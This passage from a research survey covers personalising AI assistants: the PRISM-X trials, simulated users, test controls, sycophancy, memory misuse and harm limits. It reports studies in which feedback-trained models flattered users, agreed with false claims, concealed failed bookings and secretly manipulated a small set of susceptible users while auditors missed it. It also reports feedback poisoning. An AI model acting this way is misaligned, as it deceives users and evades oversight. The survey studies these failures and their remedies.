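Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the generic one, including on emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. Pooled training accounts for about three-quarters of the gain in ratings. The individual model was rated 1.5 points higher than the pooled model, a statistically significant difference. Its lead in the final rankings was not significant, and its lead in how often participants chose its first response fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. Among participants who chose one of the two fine-tuned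 models' first responses, about 53% chose the individual model's.

Length explains part of the fine-tuned models' success. Their first responses averaged about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 with prompting, and each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individual model still beat the generic one on every measure they checked. The pooled model's advantage shrank more, and much of prompting's disadvantage disappeared. Fine-tuning also made responses more specific, more flattering and more like those of a friend, and participants favored each of these traits.

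Participants also judged which model seemed personalised to them, and they ranked the models in the same order as they had by preference. They therefore found the pooled model, which had no information about them, more personalised than the prompted model, which did. People's sense that an assistant knows them may mostly reflect how much they like its answers.

Prompts may still be able to personalise responses despite their poor result. Kirk and colleagues didn't optimise them, and much stronger models would probably use the information better. In the study, summaries received an average rating of 59 and demographic details 52, compared with 65 for individual fine-tuning.

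### Why individual training added so little

Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share more preferences than one would expect from such a diverse sample. A model trained on pooled data can also adapt to individuals indirectly, because different people ask about different things. If people who ask about religion tend to want a certain tone, the model can learn to use that tone for those questions. Participants who returned to the same subjects would then have received partly personalised answers without a user vector.

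The training data may also have included too little about each person. PRISM has about five conversations per person, and its researchers had asked the models to keep responses under 50 words, so a "detailed" user from the running example would have had little opportunity to show that preference. Meta Reward Modeling beat pooled training on PRISM by less than one point, which is consistent with this explanation, but either result could also have occurred because the users differed little from one another.

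All 530 participants were in the training data, so the study tests new choices by known users rather than adaptation to new users. It is a good test of whether preferences last, because the training choices were almost two years old. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%.

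### Which methods people accept

Kirk and colleagues also asked participants about six ways of personalising an assistant. Active methods, in which people state their preferences or rate answers, averaged 74 out of 100 for acceptability. Passive methods, which infer preferences from other information, averaged 53. Participants were least comfortable with personalisation based on physiological responses and psychological characteristics. They saw chat history as useful but felt it gave them less control.

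This is awkward for methods that learn from ordinary conversation, since they spare users from rating answers by inferring their values in the background. The survey measured attitudes after a paid study that had just asked people for many ratings, so it doesn't show how many would keep rating answers in daily use.

### Simulated users compared with the people they imitate

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's demographic details and statements about their values and preferences. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's real conversations. In the other, it ranked them after holding its own conversations.

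The simulated users' overall preferences were close to those of real users, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 across the four models. But in the version that used real conversations, pooled fine-tuning ranked above individual fine-tuning. Simulations can therefore detect large differences between methods but still rank them incorrectly when a personalised method is only slightly better than a pooled one.

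The simulations were much less accurate for individuals. GPT-4o identified a participant's favourite model 40% of the time from the real conversations and 32% of the time from conversations it generated itself. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Real participants' ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how well a perfect simulation could do.

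| Behaviour | Real participants | GPT-4o in its own conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the model in the first position best | 24% | 45% |
| Ranked the model in the last position best | 29% | 7% |
| Flattery of the assistant (1 to 10) | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Naturalness of the user's writing (1 to 10) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Repeating details from the user's profile (1 to 10) | 1.4 | 3.6 |

If a simulated user keeps repeating its description, as in the last row, an assistant can infer the user's profile far more easily than it could from a real conversation. Simulated users also tended to raise safe subjects, such as remote work and universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. Simulated users differed less from one another than real people did, so training on them exposes an assistant to a narrower range of people.

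These findings come from GPT-4o with a fairly simple prompt, and newer simulators may be more realistic. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) found that the field still relies heavily on such methods. Of the 31 personalisation papers it examined from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, 18 used datasets of synthetic users, 17 used language models as judges, and only two included studies with real end users.

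Balepur and colleagues built a system that infers a researcher's interests from papers they select and then writes reports for them. It did well in tests with synthetic users. The team then interviewed 21 computer scientists for 90 minutes each while the participants used the system. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the earlier tests had missed. For example, some profiles applied a detail from one paper to all of a person's work, and some suggestions narrowed the report too much.

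The researchers then gave four language models definitions of the errors and worked examples, and asked them to predict which outputs the participants had liked. None did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. The participants were a small group from one profession, but judges that seemed adequate on synthetic data had missed the errors.

### Controls for a convincing test

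A personalised model needs to beat a pooled model trained on the same data. If PRISM-X had used only the generic model as a baseline, the whole 5.8-point gain would have seemed to come from personalisation, when individual training added only 1.5 points.

Researchers should also give the model another person's choices or vector in place of the user's. If the user likes the resulting answers just as much, the model hasn't learned anything useful about that user. PRISM-X and the human trials of PReF and FSPO didn't include this condition.

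The running example shows why a test needs both controls. Suppose 80% of users always want short answers and 20% always want detailed ones. A pooled model that gives everybody short answers satisfies 80% of users. A perfect personalised model that receives a random other person's choices satisfies 68%, because two random people want the same kind of answer 68% of the time. A method that satisfies 75% of users when given their own choices would therefore beat the wrong-person control but still be worse than no personalisation.

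A third comparison should give the same evidence to a model without the special training, for example by using the original prompt in Byrne and colleagues' study or a few examples from the person's history. Without this comparison, a benefit from the evidence alone could be mistaken for a benefit from the training.

Users should judge the answers written for them themselves, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The answers should appear in random order and have similar lengths. Asking people to repeat some judgements would show how much of the remaining error comes from their own inconsistency. Researchers should report results separately for known users, new users and people from an unfamiliar population, because an average over all three can hide a failure in one.

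Detecting a small advantage also requires many participants. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true preference rate of 53% from 50%, researchers need about 2,200 independent choices. FSPO's human study collected 550 and PReF's collected 420, and several choices by one person provide less information than the same number by different people. Trials of that size can detect a strong preference for a model's answers over a baseline's, but they are too small to detect an advantage over pooled training as slight as the one in PRISM-X.

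## When adapting to a user becomes sycophancy

An assistant is sycophantic if it agrees with or validates a user when it should correct, qualify or resist what the user says. In a trial that counts which answers people prefer, flattery can look like successful personalisation. In PRISM-X, fine-tuning made answers more flattering, and participants favoured flattering answers. Methods that learn from a user's choices are especially prone to sycophancy, because a liking for agreement affects those choices in the same way as a liking for short answers.

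### How a liking for agreement enters the reward

In PReF, a user's reward is a weighted sum of qualities such as length and formality, and agreement with the user can be one of them. If a user often picks the answer that agrees with her, including when she is wrong, an accurate estimate of her reward gives agreement a positive weight. An assistant that maximises this reward will agree with her more often. More data of the same kind won't correct this, because the estimate already predicts her choices well.

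Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training magnifies a leaning toward agreement. RLHF weights each response by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting model. Agreement with a false belief therefore becomes more common whenever responses that endorse the belief have a higher average weight than those that don't. Suppose a user with a false belief picks the agreeing answer over the alternative 62% of the time, which makes its reward about 0.49 higher. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, training raises this to 29% when β is 1 and to 97% when β is 0.1.

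Shapira and colleagues analyse a reward shared by all users, but a personal reward can make sycophancy worse for some of them. Suppose half of an assistant's users lean towards agreement in this way and the other half lean equally towards correction. In the pooled data the two answers win equally often, so pooled training leaves the rate of agreement at 20%. With personal rewards and a β of 0.1, the assistant would almost never agree with the second half, but it would agree 97% of the time with the first half, who are less inclined to seek correction.

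Training on ordinary product feedback, such as a thumbs-up, carries the same risk. According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), developers are interested in this training partly because it could make models more personalised. In the paper's simulations, models trained this way learned to win approval with manipulative tactics that standard tests might miss.

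### What an assistant can adapt

Agreement is often the right response. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assistant should affirm valid claims and respect genuine preferences. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as giving a user's unsupported assertion more weight than it warrants. A good argument or credible new information should still change the assistant's answer.

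An assistant can safely adapt its tone, its level of detail and the order of its points to the user, and it can adapt its advice to the user's priorities. A cautious person and an ambitious one may need different advice about the same investment, but the investment is equally likely to fail for both. Factual claims and assessments of the user's work shouldn't depend on what the user would like to hear.

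*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives simple examples of adapting to a user becoming sycophancy. A model shouldn't name a city as a country's capital because the user likes it, or rank the user's favourite laptop above one with better specifications. A user's preference for concise writing is a good reason to keep replies to her short, but not to leave required details out of her team's report.

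The distinction is harder to apply when one answer contains both kinds of content. Suppose a user who likes encouragement submits a plan for a lunch-delivery business. She will charge $9 a meal, but ingredients and delivery cost $11. If she sells 500 meals a month, she will lose $1,000 a month before rent, and selling more will increase the loss.

Suppose two users ask an assistant to assess the same plan for selling meals, which has 60 customers signed up but loses $2 on every meal. For a user who wants encouragement, the assistant might start with the 60 customers, then explain the loss without blame and offer to help find a price that covers her costs. For a user who likes bluntness, it could open with the loss and skip the praise. Both users would learn about the loss and that the plan can't work as it stands. If the assistant tells the first user only that her plan is promising, it has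 changed its assessment to please her. Developers can check for this by submitting the same plan with different user profiles and seeing whether the assessment changes.

Her earlier choices may not show what kind of encouragement she wants. If every warm answer she picked also endorsed her ideas, developers can't tell from those choices whether she liked the warmth or the endorsement. They could find out by having her choose between two equally warm answers, only one of which mentions the loss.

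But this question would only show what she prefers, not what the assistant should do. She might pick the answer that leaves out the loss even though she cares far more about having a business that survives.

### Tests with people's own conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model behaves when its prompt includes a real person's history. For about two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions. They averaged 90 queries each, and the average conversation was about 34,000 tokens long.

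The researchers then studied agreement sycophancy, which means being too affirming or flattering, and perspective sycophancy, which means reflecting the user's viewpoint too closely. To measure agreement sycophancy, they adapted ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which readers had judged to show the poster in the wrong. Five models answered each scenario with and without a participant's history, and GPT-4o labeled an answer sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong.

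| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the participant's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

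The memory profiles were summaries of the same conversations, so they added no information about the participants. Their much larger effect on the first three models must come from the format or from the accompanying prompt, which told the model to personalise its answer. Jain and colleagues also suspect this instruction. Llama's 25-point rise is less reliable than the other figures, because its answers were gibberish for 38% of the participants' conversations and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

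Some of the increase in agreement occurred without the model learning anything about the user. Unrelated synthetic conversations with no personal details raised agreement by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The researchers also measured how well two of the models understood participants' personalities, and this made no significant difference to agreement.

Perspective sycophancy followed a different pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained government policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and participants rated how closely the explanations matched their own political views on a four-point scale. Adding a participant's conversations did not significantly change the ratings on average. But when a model could infer the participant's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher than when it could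 infer nothing.

Training a model to infer a user's values more accurately may also lead it to mirror that user's views more. Whether mirroring is a fault depends on the task. Jain and colleagues suggest that some mirroring may help in personal advice, but that in political discussion it can reinforce the views a person already holds.

### Judging whether agreement is warranted

Jain and colleagues could treat any full agreement as a failure because readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted a measure that would also work when the user might be right. Their grader, a language model, first gives each of the user's claims a label such as valid, invalid, contested, or rooted in faith or moral values. It then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response counts as inappropriate agreement if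 it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

In one example, a user plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency. The assistant raises concerns, and the user replies that they have done their research and only want help finding a good interest rate. Praising the user's preparation and listing lenders would be sycophantic, because the assistant would be abandoning a sound objection under pressure. A better answer would respect the user's right to decide but discuss the risk before helping with the loan.

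The grader matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of 299 responses. In all 24 disagreements, it flagged a response that the majority had accepted, so the study's absolute rates are probably somewhat high. This should affect comparisons between conditions less.

### Agreement in the training data

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their grader to three datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Each figure in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response had more of the quality, minus the share in which it had less.

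| What the researchers compared | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Validation, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Validation, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Inappropriate agreement | +2.3% | +2.0% | +0.1% |
| Inappropriate pushback | −2.5% | −4.1% | −0.7% |

People preferred validating answers, but only slightly, and often when the user was right. The main exception is Chatbot Arena, whose users favoured validation of invalid moral claims by a wide margin. In all three datasets, people disliked unwarranted pushback at least as much as they liked unwarranted agreement.

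These averages are less reassuring about personalised training. The average preference can be small even when some people strongly want agreement and others want correction, and personalised methods are designed to detect such differences. The study doesn't report how much individual raters differed, though it found a stronger preference for validation when users signalled that they didn't want to be challenged.

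Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, give another reason to doubt that pooled preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They ran three sycophancy tests on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 at successive stages of training. After learning to imitate example answers, but before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. A developer who personalises one of these models would therefore start with one that is already sycophantic.

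An automated judge's grading criteria can also encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to lead a judge to favour sycophantic answers. They had Claude Opus write two sets of criteria for each value, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

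They then trained Llama 3.2 3B on each set by reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% for models trained on the criteria that emphasised the values and 36.9% for those trained on the opposing criteria, a gap of 2.95 points. The gap was still growing when training ended. It was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

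The effect is modest, and the researchers chose values likely to produce it. It still matters for methods such as P-GenRM, which writes scoring criteria for each user. If P-GenRM infers that someone wants support, its criteria could reward agreement in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

### Putting a profile before the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a test set called SycoDrift and used it for both the models trained on those grading criteria and their last experiment, on personalisation. It contains 3,298 messages from 953 synthetic people, each written to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a doubtful claim. The messages vary in subject, the kind of pressure they apply, the stakes and how open the person seems to disagreement. In one, a student has built a college application essay around an unsupported statistic about housing policies and mental health. The application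 is due in three days, and the student asks whether the approach is on the right track.

Fourteen models answered the same messages preceded by different material. Without that material, they agreed inappropriately about 22% of the time on average.

| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The person's own profile | +6.97 points |
| Another person's profile | +0.35 points (not significant) |
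| The person's own conversation (32,000 tokens) | +1.7 points |
| Another person's conversation | +2.2 points |
| Maths, science and coding questions of similar length | −1.45 points |
| The person's own profile, then maths, science and coding questions | +2.42 points |
| The person's own profile, then their own conversation | +3.53 points |

A one-paragraph profile had the largest effect on agreement when it belonged to the right person and came directly before the message. Conversations increased agreement even when they came from a different user, so personal conversation may make a model more agreeable whether or not it reveals anything about the current user. An equally long series of technical questions slightly reduced agreement, so length can't explain the increase.

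All 14 models became more sycophantic with the matching profile. The increase was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, which had hardly ever agreed inappropriately to begin with. Together with GPT 5.1's result in Jain and colleagues' study, this suggests that giving a model a user's profile doesn't have to make it much more sycophantic.

The test probably overstates the effect in ordinary use. A language model wrote each message to exploit something in the person's profile, such as expertise that the person treats as authority on an unrelated subject. Real profiles rarely match a question so closely. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning modes, and reasoning might make the effect larger or smaller.

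Both studies added material to models that were already trained, and neither trained a model to infer values. Their results therefore apply most directly to methods that put a description of the user in the prompt, such as SynthesizeMe and PLUS. Any similar effect in VPL or Meta Reward Modeling, which represent the user as numbers, is an inference. Training on users' choices could strengthen the effect if those users favored responses that agreed with them, or weaken it if they favored responses that corrected them.

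### Memories that intrude

Sycophancy is one of several ways an assistant can overuse what it knows about someone. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) tests for sycophancy, irrelevant personal references, and answers that keep returning to the same few facts. The benchmark has 1,700 questions based on the histories of 20 speakers. Adding a memory system lowered models' scores by 26% to 61%, and systems that organised memories more elaborately generally did worse than simple retrieval.

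The overall scores mostly reflect problems other than sycophancy, since about half the questions are about repetition. An assistant without memory also has no personal details to misuse. The questions about factual sycophancy are more informative. A higher score on them means more resistance to the user's mistakes, and GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it.

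A single remembered remark can make a model much less accurate. When Xiang and colleagues placed a mistaken memory before factual questions, such as a user's recollection from school that the Great Wall is visible from space, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56% to 40%. *PersistBench* (2026) also tests whether a stored belief or attribute influences an answer that should be the same for everyone.

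*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tries to learn how an assistant should use memory, based on which answers users themselves prefer. This should help with irrelevant references to remembered information, which users can easily notice. It is less likely to prevent sycophancy, because users may prefer answers that agree with mistaken beliefs the assistant remembers them holding.

### Remedies

One remedy is to add a reward for accuracy that is the same for every user:

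total reward = r(x, y, u) + κ × accuracy(x, y)

The weight κ must be large enough for accuracy to count more than the user's liking for agreement. If the flattering review of the lunch business scores 2 points higher on the personal reward, and the honest one scores 1 point higher on accuracy, κ must be more than 2. No fixed value is safe for a method like VPL, whose rewards can become very large for users who choose consistently. A stricter rule would avoid this problem by first rejecting answers that fail an accuracy check, then using the personal reward to choose among the rest.

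Both versions need a reliable measure of accuracy. A program can check that $9 is less than $11, but deciding whether a market is big enough takes judgement, and an automated judge may itself be biased towards agreement.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with the user. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from raising agreement with false beliefs above the starting model's level. In the earlier example, it would cancel the reward lead of 0.49 and keep the rate at 20%. It wouldn't reduce the sycophancy already in the starting model, which Yang and colleagues' results suggest is most of it. Developers also need to know which prompts contain a false belief, because penalising all agreement would discourage the assistant from confirming what users get right.

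Developers can instead limit where adaptation applies. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, do this inside the model while it answers. A small classifier uses the model's internal activity to estimate the probability that the user's history is distorting a factual answer. In the simplest version, the system replaces the activity at one layer with what the model would have produced without the history, but only if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

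They tested their method on 1,000 questions. The answers to half depended on the user's history, and the answers to the other half were the same for everybody. The method raised the combined score on the two halves by more than 50% on average. But this kind of switch suits questions that are either personal or factual. The lunch-business user needs a personalised tone and an impersonal assessment in the same answer, and removing her history would remove its influence on both.

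For mixed cases, an assistant could assess the plan without seeing the profile, then use the profile to rewrite the assessment in a suitable tone. A final check would confirm that the rewrite still mentions the loss and its severity. Simply filtering memories seems less promising because, in Hu and colleagues' tests, the filters and summaries that most reduced overuse also tended to make the assistant worse at recalling facts it needed about the user.

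Any remedy also needs a test that penalises needless disagreement. SycoDrift contains no valid claims, so a model that challenged every user would get a perfect score. Xiang and colleagues avoid this by including some tasks, such as recommendations, where the assistant should use a remembered preference and others where it should ignore one.

Developers could build a stricter test from the lunch business by submitting the plan twice, once with meals priced at $9 and once at $14, where each meal earns $3. They could pair each version with two user profiles, one of someone who likes encouragement and one of someone who likes bluntness. The assistant would pass only if it identified the loss at $9 and the profit at $14 for both users. It would fail if it always approved, always objected, or changed its verdict with the profile. Users with each preference could then judge whether the tone suited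 them.

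## When the inferred preference is harmful

Suppose an assistant offers a user pairs of jokes, and nine times out of ten she picks the one that mocks an ethnic group. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that joke's reward is about 2.2 higher for her than the other joke's, the same gap as between detailed and brief answers for a user who picks the detailed one equally often. The choices alone don't show which preference is harmful. A method that predicts choices accurately will learn both preferences, and an assistant that maximises the resulting reward will act on both. Users can also prefer agreement with false claims, dangerous advice, contempt for other people, or an assistant they come to depend on.

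### Whom the preference harms

When a user prefers jokes that insult other people, the reward inferred from her choices leaves out the harm to those people, because they never compared any answers. More data from her can't correct this.

The case for overriding a user's preference is weaker when the harm falls on the user herself. Someone who keeps choosing tips on climbing without a rope may understand the danger and accept it, but a user who keeps choosing answers that tell her she can stop a prescribed medicine may not understand the risk she is taking.

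People also have preferences they would disown on reflection. Each night, a lonely user may pick the reply that keeps the conversation going over the one that suggests calling a friend, then regret it in the morning. Preference comparisons record only what users picked, so they can't show that the climber would defend his choices and the lonely user wouldn't. To distinguish these cases, an assistant would have to ask users at a calmer moment or let them set rules for themselves in advance.

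Dependence is especially hard to remove because it comes from the same qualities that make an assistant useful. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists a corresponding risk for many of the benefits of personalisation. A model that meets a user's needs better is easier to over-rely on, and users are more likely to form an unhealthy attachment to one that seems more empathetic.

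### Losing safety while learning tastes

Training on personal preferences can also make a model less safe even when no user wants anything harmful. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods on three datasets. P-SOUPS has six simulated users with opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, and at least 30% of them disagree with the majority on almost every pair of responses. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models simulate the users. The third dataset contains the choices of the five most active annotators of Reddit summaries, who mostly agree.

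The table shows how often each method predicted users' choices after training on the most data, which was 35,000 to 100,000 comparisons.

| Method | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model without further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Three similar past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Pooled reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Pooled model with the user's ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
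| Group Preference Optimization | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Stored user vector, with P-DPO's two-part loss | 86% | 88% | 68% |

Separate models did well here because they had far more data than a real user would supply. Dong and colleagues tested how well the methods adapt to new Personal-LLM users given 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. Group Preference Optimization reached 83% with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100 or 300, the same as separate models trained on the full data. The pooled model stayed at 74%. Using the reward model of the most similar known user gave 73% to 75%, and fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's choices gave only 71% to 73%.

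User 8 in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority on only a third of pairs. Pooled training lowered accuracy in predicting this user's choices from 40% to 35%. The stored vector reached 57%, its lowest accuracy for any user, while a separate model reached 71% and Group Preference Optimization reached 81%. But Group Preference Optimization fell below 50% for two other users. VPL had exactly the same accuracy as the pooled model for each of the eight users, as one would expect if its reward model did not use the user vector.

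A method that can learn User 8's harmless tastes could equally learn an unusual taste for contempt, so protecting minority preferences and limiting harmful ones have to be separate tasks.

Dong and colleagues then took a reward model that already scored well on the original version of the RewardBench test, trained it on each dataset and tested it again. It had scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning before this training.

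| Score after training (safety / reasoning) | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 70% / 58% | 83% / 75% | 87% / 83% |
| User's ID in the prompt | 70% / 54% | 83% / 75% | 93% / 83% |
| Separate model for each user | 82% / 77% | 88% / 83% | 93% / 84% |

Dong and colleagues report a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, although the largest falls in their detailed results are 22 points for safety and 30 for reasoning. They call this a "personalization tax" and attribute it to optimising for individual preferences. But the pooled model lost more than the separate ones on every dataset, which suggests a different cause. The pooled and user-ID models also failed to learn P-SOUPS users' tastes at all, so conflicting labels seem to have damaged what the model already knew. P-SOUPS users differ only in matters such as style, so the results show a model losing its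 earlier safety training rather than learning that somebody wants unsafe answers.

The safety scores are averages over users, so they don't show whether the models for unusual users lost more safety. The experiments used Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, and current models may lose more or less safety under the same training.

### Learning which users to exploit

A model can also learn that harmful behaviour pleases only certain people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. Before training, a version of Llama 3 8B behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging harmful behaviour and concealing its own failures where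 this earned approval. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same way.

In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then made only some users approve of encouragement they shouldn't have received. Even when these susceptible users were 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them from details in their background and treated everyone else properly.

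The 98% of users who aren't susceptible to a harmful answer don't protect the 2% who are if the model can tell them apart. Suppose the answer earns 1 extra point of reward from a susceptible user and loses 1 point with anyone else. Giving it to everyone changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training discourages it. Giving it only to susceptible users changes the average by +0.02. This targeting raises the average however small the susceptible group is, because the rewards from other users don't change.

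Such behaviour is also hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. At that same 2% rate, the trained model scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples, though it improved the benchmark scores. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, which is harder to notice.

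No real people took part, and a language model wrote the background details that indicated which users were susceptible. The targeting persisted even when those details didn't describe the users as gullible. The researchers expect that using a separate model for each user would make the problem worse, but they didn't test this. Paid annotators are a safer source of feedback in one respect, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer.

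Later studies use real participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) focuses on measuring and detecting manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

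### A limit that the user's choices cannot move

The main remedy is to personalise the reward and keep the limits on harm the same for everyone:

for each user u, maximise: average r(x, y, u) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

subject to: c(x, y) ≤ d for every response y that the assistant gives

Here c scores how harmful a response is, and d is the highest score allowed. The reward r depends on the user, but c does not. Developers fit c on other data and freeze it before the user makes any choices, so her choices can't change it.

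Suppose the assistant has three jokes for the user who likes sneering ones:

| Joke | Her reward | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Sneers at an ethnic group | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Mocks a politician's vanity | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Harmless pun | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 0.2, the assistant tells the joke about the politician, which is the permitted joke the user likes best, rather than the joke that would offend nobody.

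Developers could instead subtract λ · c from the reward, but if λ is fixed, very large personal rewards can outweigh this penalty, just as they can outweigh a fixed weight on accuracy. A hard limit avoids this. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes one way to build such a limit into training, which is to define a set of permitted policies from yes-or-no safety labels and fit preferences within that set, without learning separate reward and cost functions.

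A limit on harmful answers has to hold for each user, not only on average. If developers allow harmful answers in 1% of all conversations and 2% of users are susceptible, a model could comply by giving harmful answers in half of its conversations with those users.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that Meta Reward Modeling enforces no shared limit. They suggest either adding safety constraints during meta-training or filtering outputs with a shared safety model. Only the filter clearly meets the condition that users' data can't change the limit. Constraints during meta-training would shape the base rewards and starting weights, but a new user's choices would still change that user's weights. Cai and colleagues also warn that a reward trained only on someone's past choices may amplify extreme preferences. A user who picked mildly contemptuous jokes could receive more contemptuous ones than any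 she had chosen.

The harm score shouldn't be trained on ordinary user feedback either. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), when a company retrains a shared model on users' ratings, a small amount of malicious feedback from people with no special access can make the model give incorrect information. A harm score trained on the same ratings might be just as easy to corrupt.

But a score that ignores the user also ignores legitimate differences between users, so a toxicologist and a curious teenager would get the same answer about a poison. *Palette* (2026) therefore defines a set of legitimate requests for each user, which can include some that general safety rules forbid but the user's profession justifies. Other users need stricter limits than the general ones. *SafeCRS* (2026), which studies conversational recommender systems, argues that universal rules miss sensitivities that depend on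 a person's age, culture or history of trauma. For example, a horror film that suits most adults may be a bad suggestion for someone with a history of trauma.

These exceptions fit the shared constraint if user data can tighten the limits but not loosen them:

permitted for u = (allowed for everyone, or authorised for u by someone else) and not ruled out by u

A hospital could authorise its toxicologist to receive dangerous answers, but a user couldn't gain the same access by repeatedly choosing them. The assistant could still infer from someone's choices that she wants to avoid horror films. If it were wrong, she would miss some recommendations, but the mistake wouldn't endanger anyone.

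### Extracting limits from a crowd

Somebody has to decide what c should measure. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to recover it from the choices of people who want different things but avoid the same dangers. They split each user's reward in two:

r(user) = personal part + shared part, where the shared part is −K for anything unsafe and 0 otherwise

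If K is large enough, every user prefers every safe option to every unsafe one. For a single answer, K must be more than twice the largest personal reward in absolute value. Lin and Brown proved that a pooled reward model with unlimited data then ranks all safe options above all unsafe ones.

But the pooled model also learns personal tastes, mostly those of whoever supplied the most data. With three options, if one type of user supplies more than two-thirds of the comparisons, the model's full ranking is certain to match theirs. A developer who adds this reward to a new task would bring in that group's goals along with the caution that all users share.

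Lin and Brown combine behaviours instead of rewards. They use VPL's encoder to sort the crowd's choices by type of user and train a policy for each type. For a new task, a second policy chooses which of these behaviours to use at each step and learns only from the new task's reward. Since every behaviour avoids what the crowd avoided, the combination should too, even though nobody told the system what counts as unsafe.

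The method was tested mainly on six simulated control tasks, such as moving quickly without entering forbidden areas. Two versions reduced safety violations to 2% and 3% of the level reached by a system trained on the task alone. They kept 92% to 93% of the task performance of a system that had access to the true safety signal. The only language test was very small, with a single question about pets, safe and harmful answers in three categories, and two simulated users who ranked the categories in opposite orders. On two new tasks, the method chose no harmful answers, while a system trained on the task alone chose them 24% of the time. However, the method scored lower on the tasks, at 0.75 compared with 0.95.

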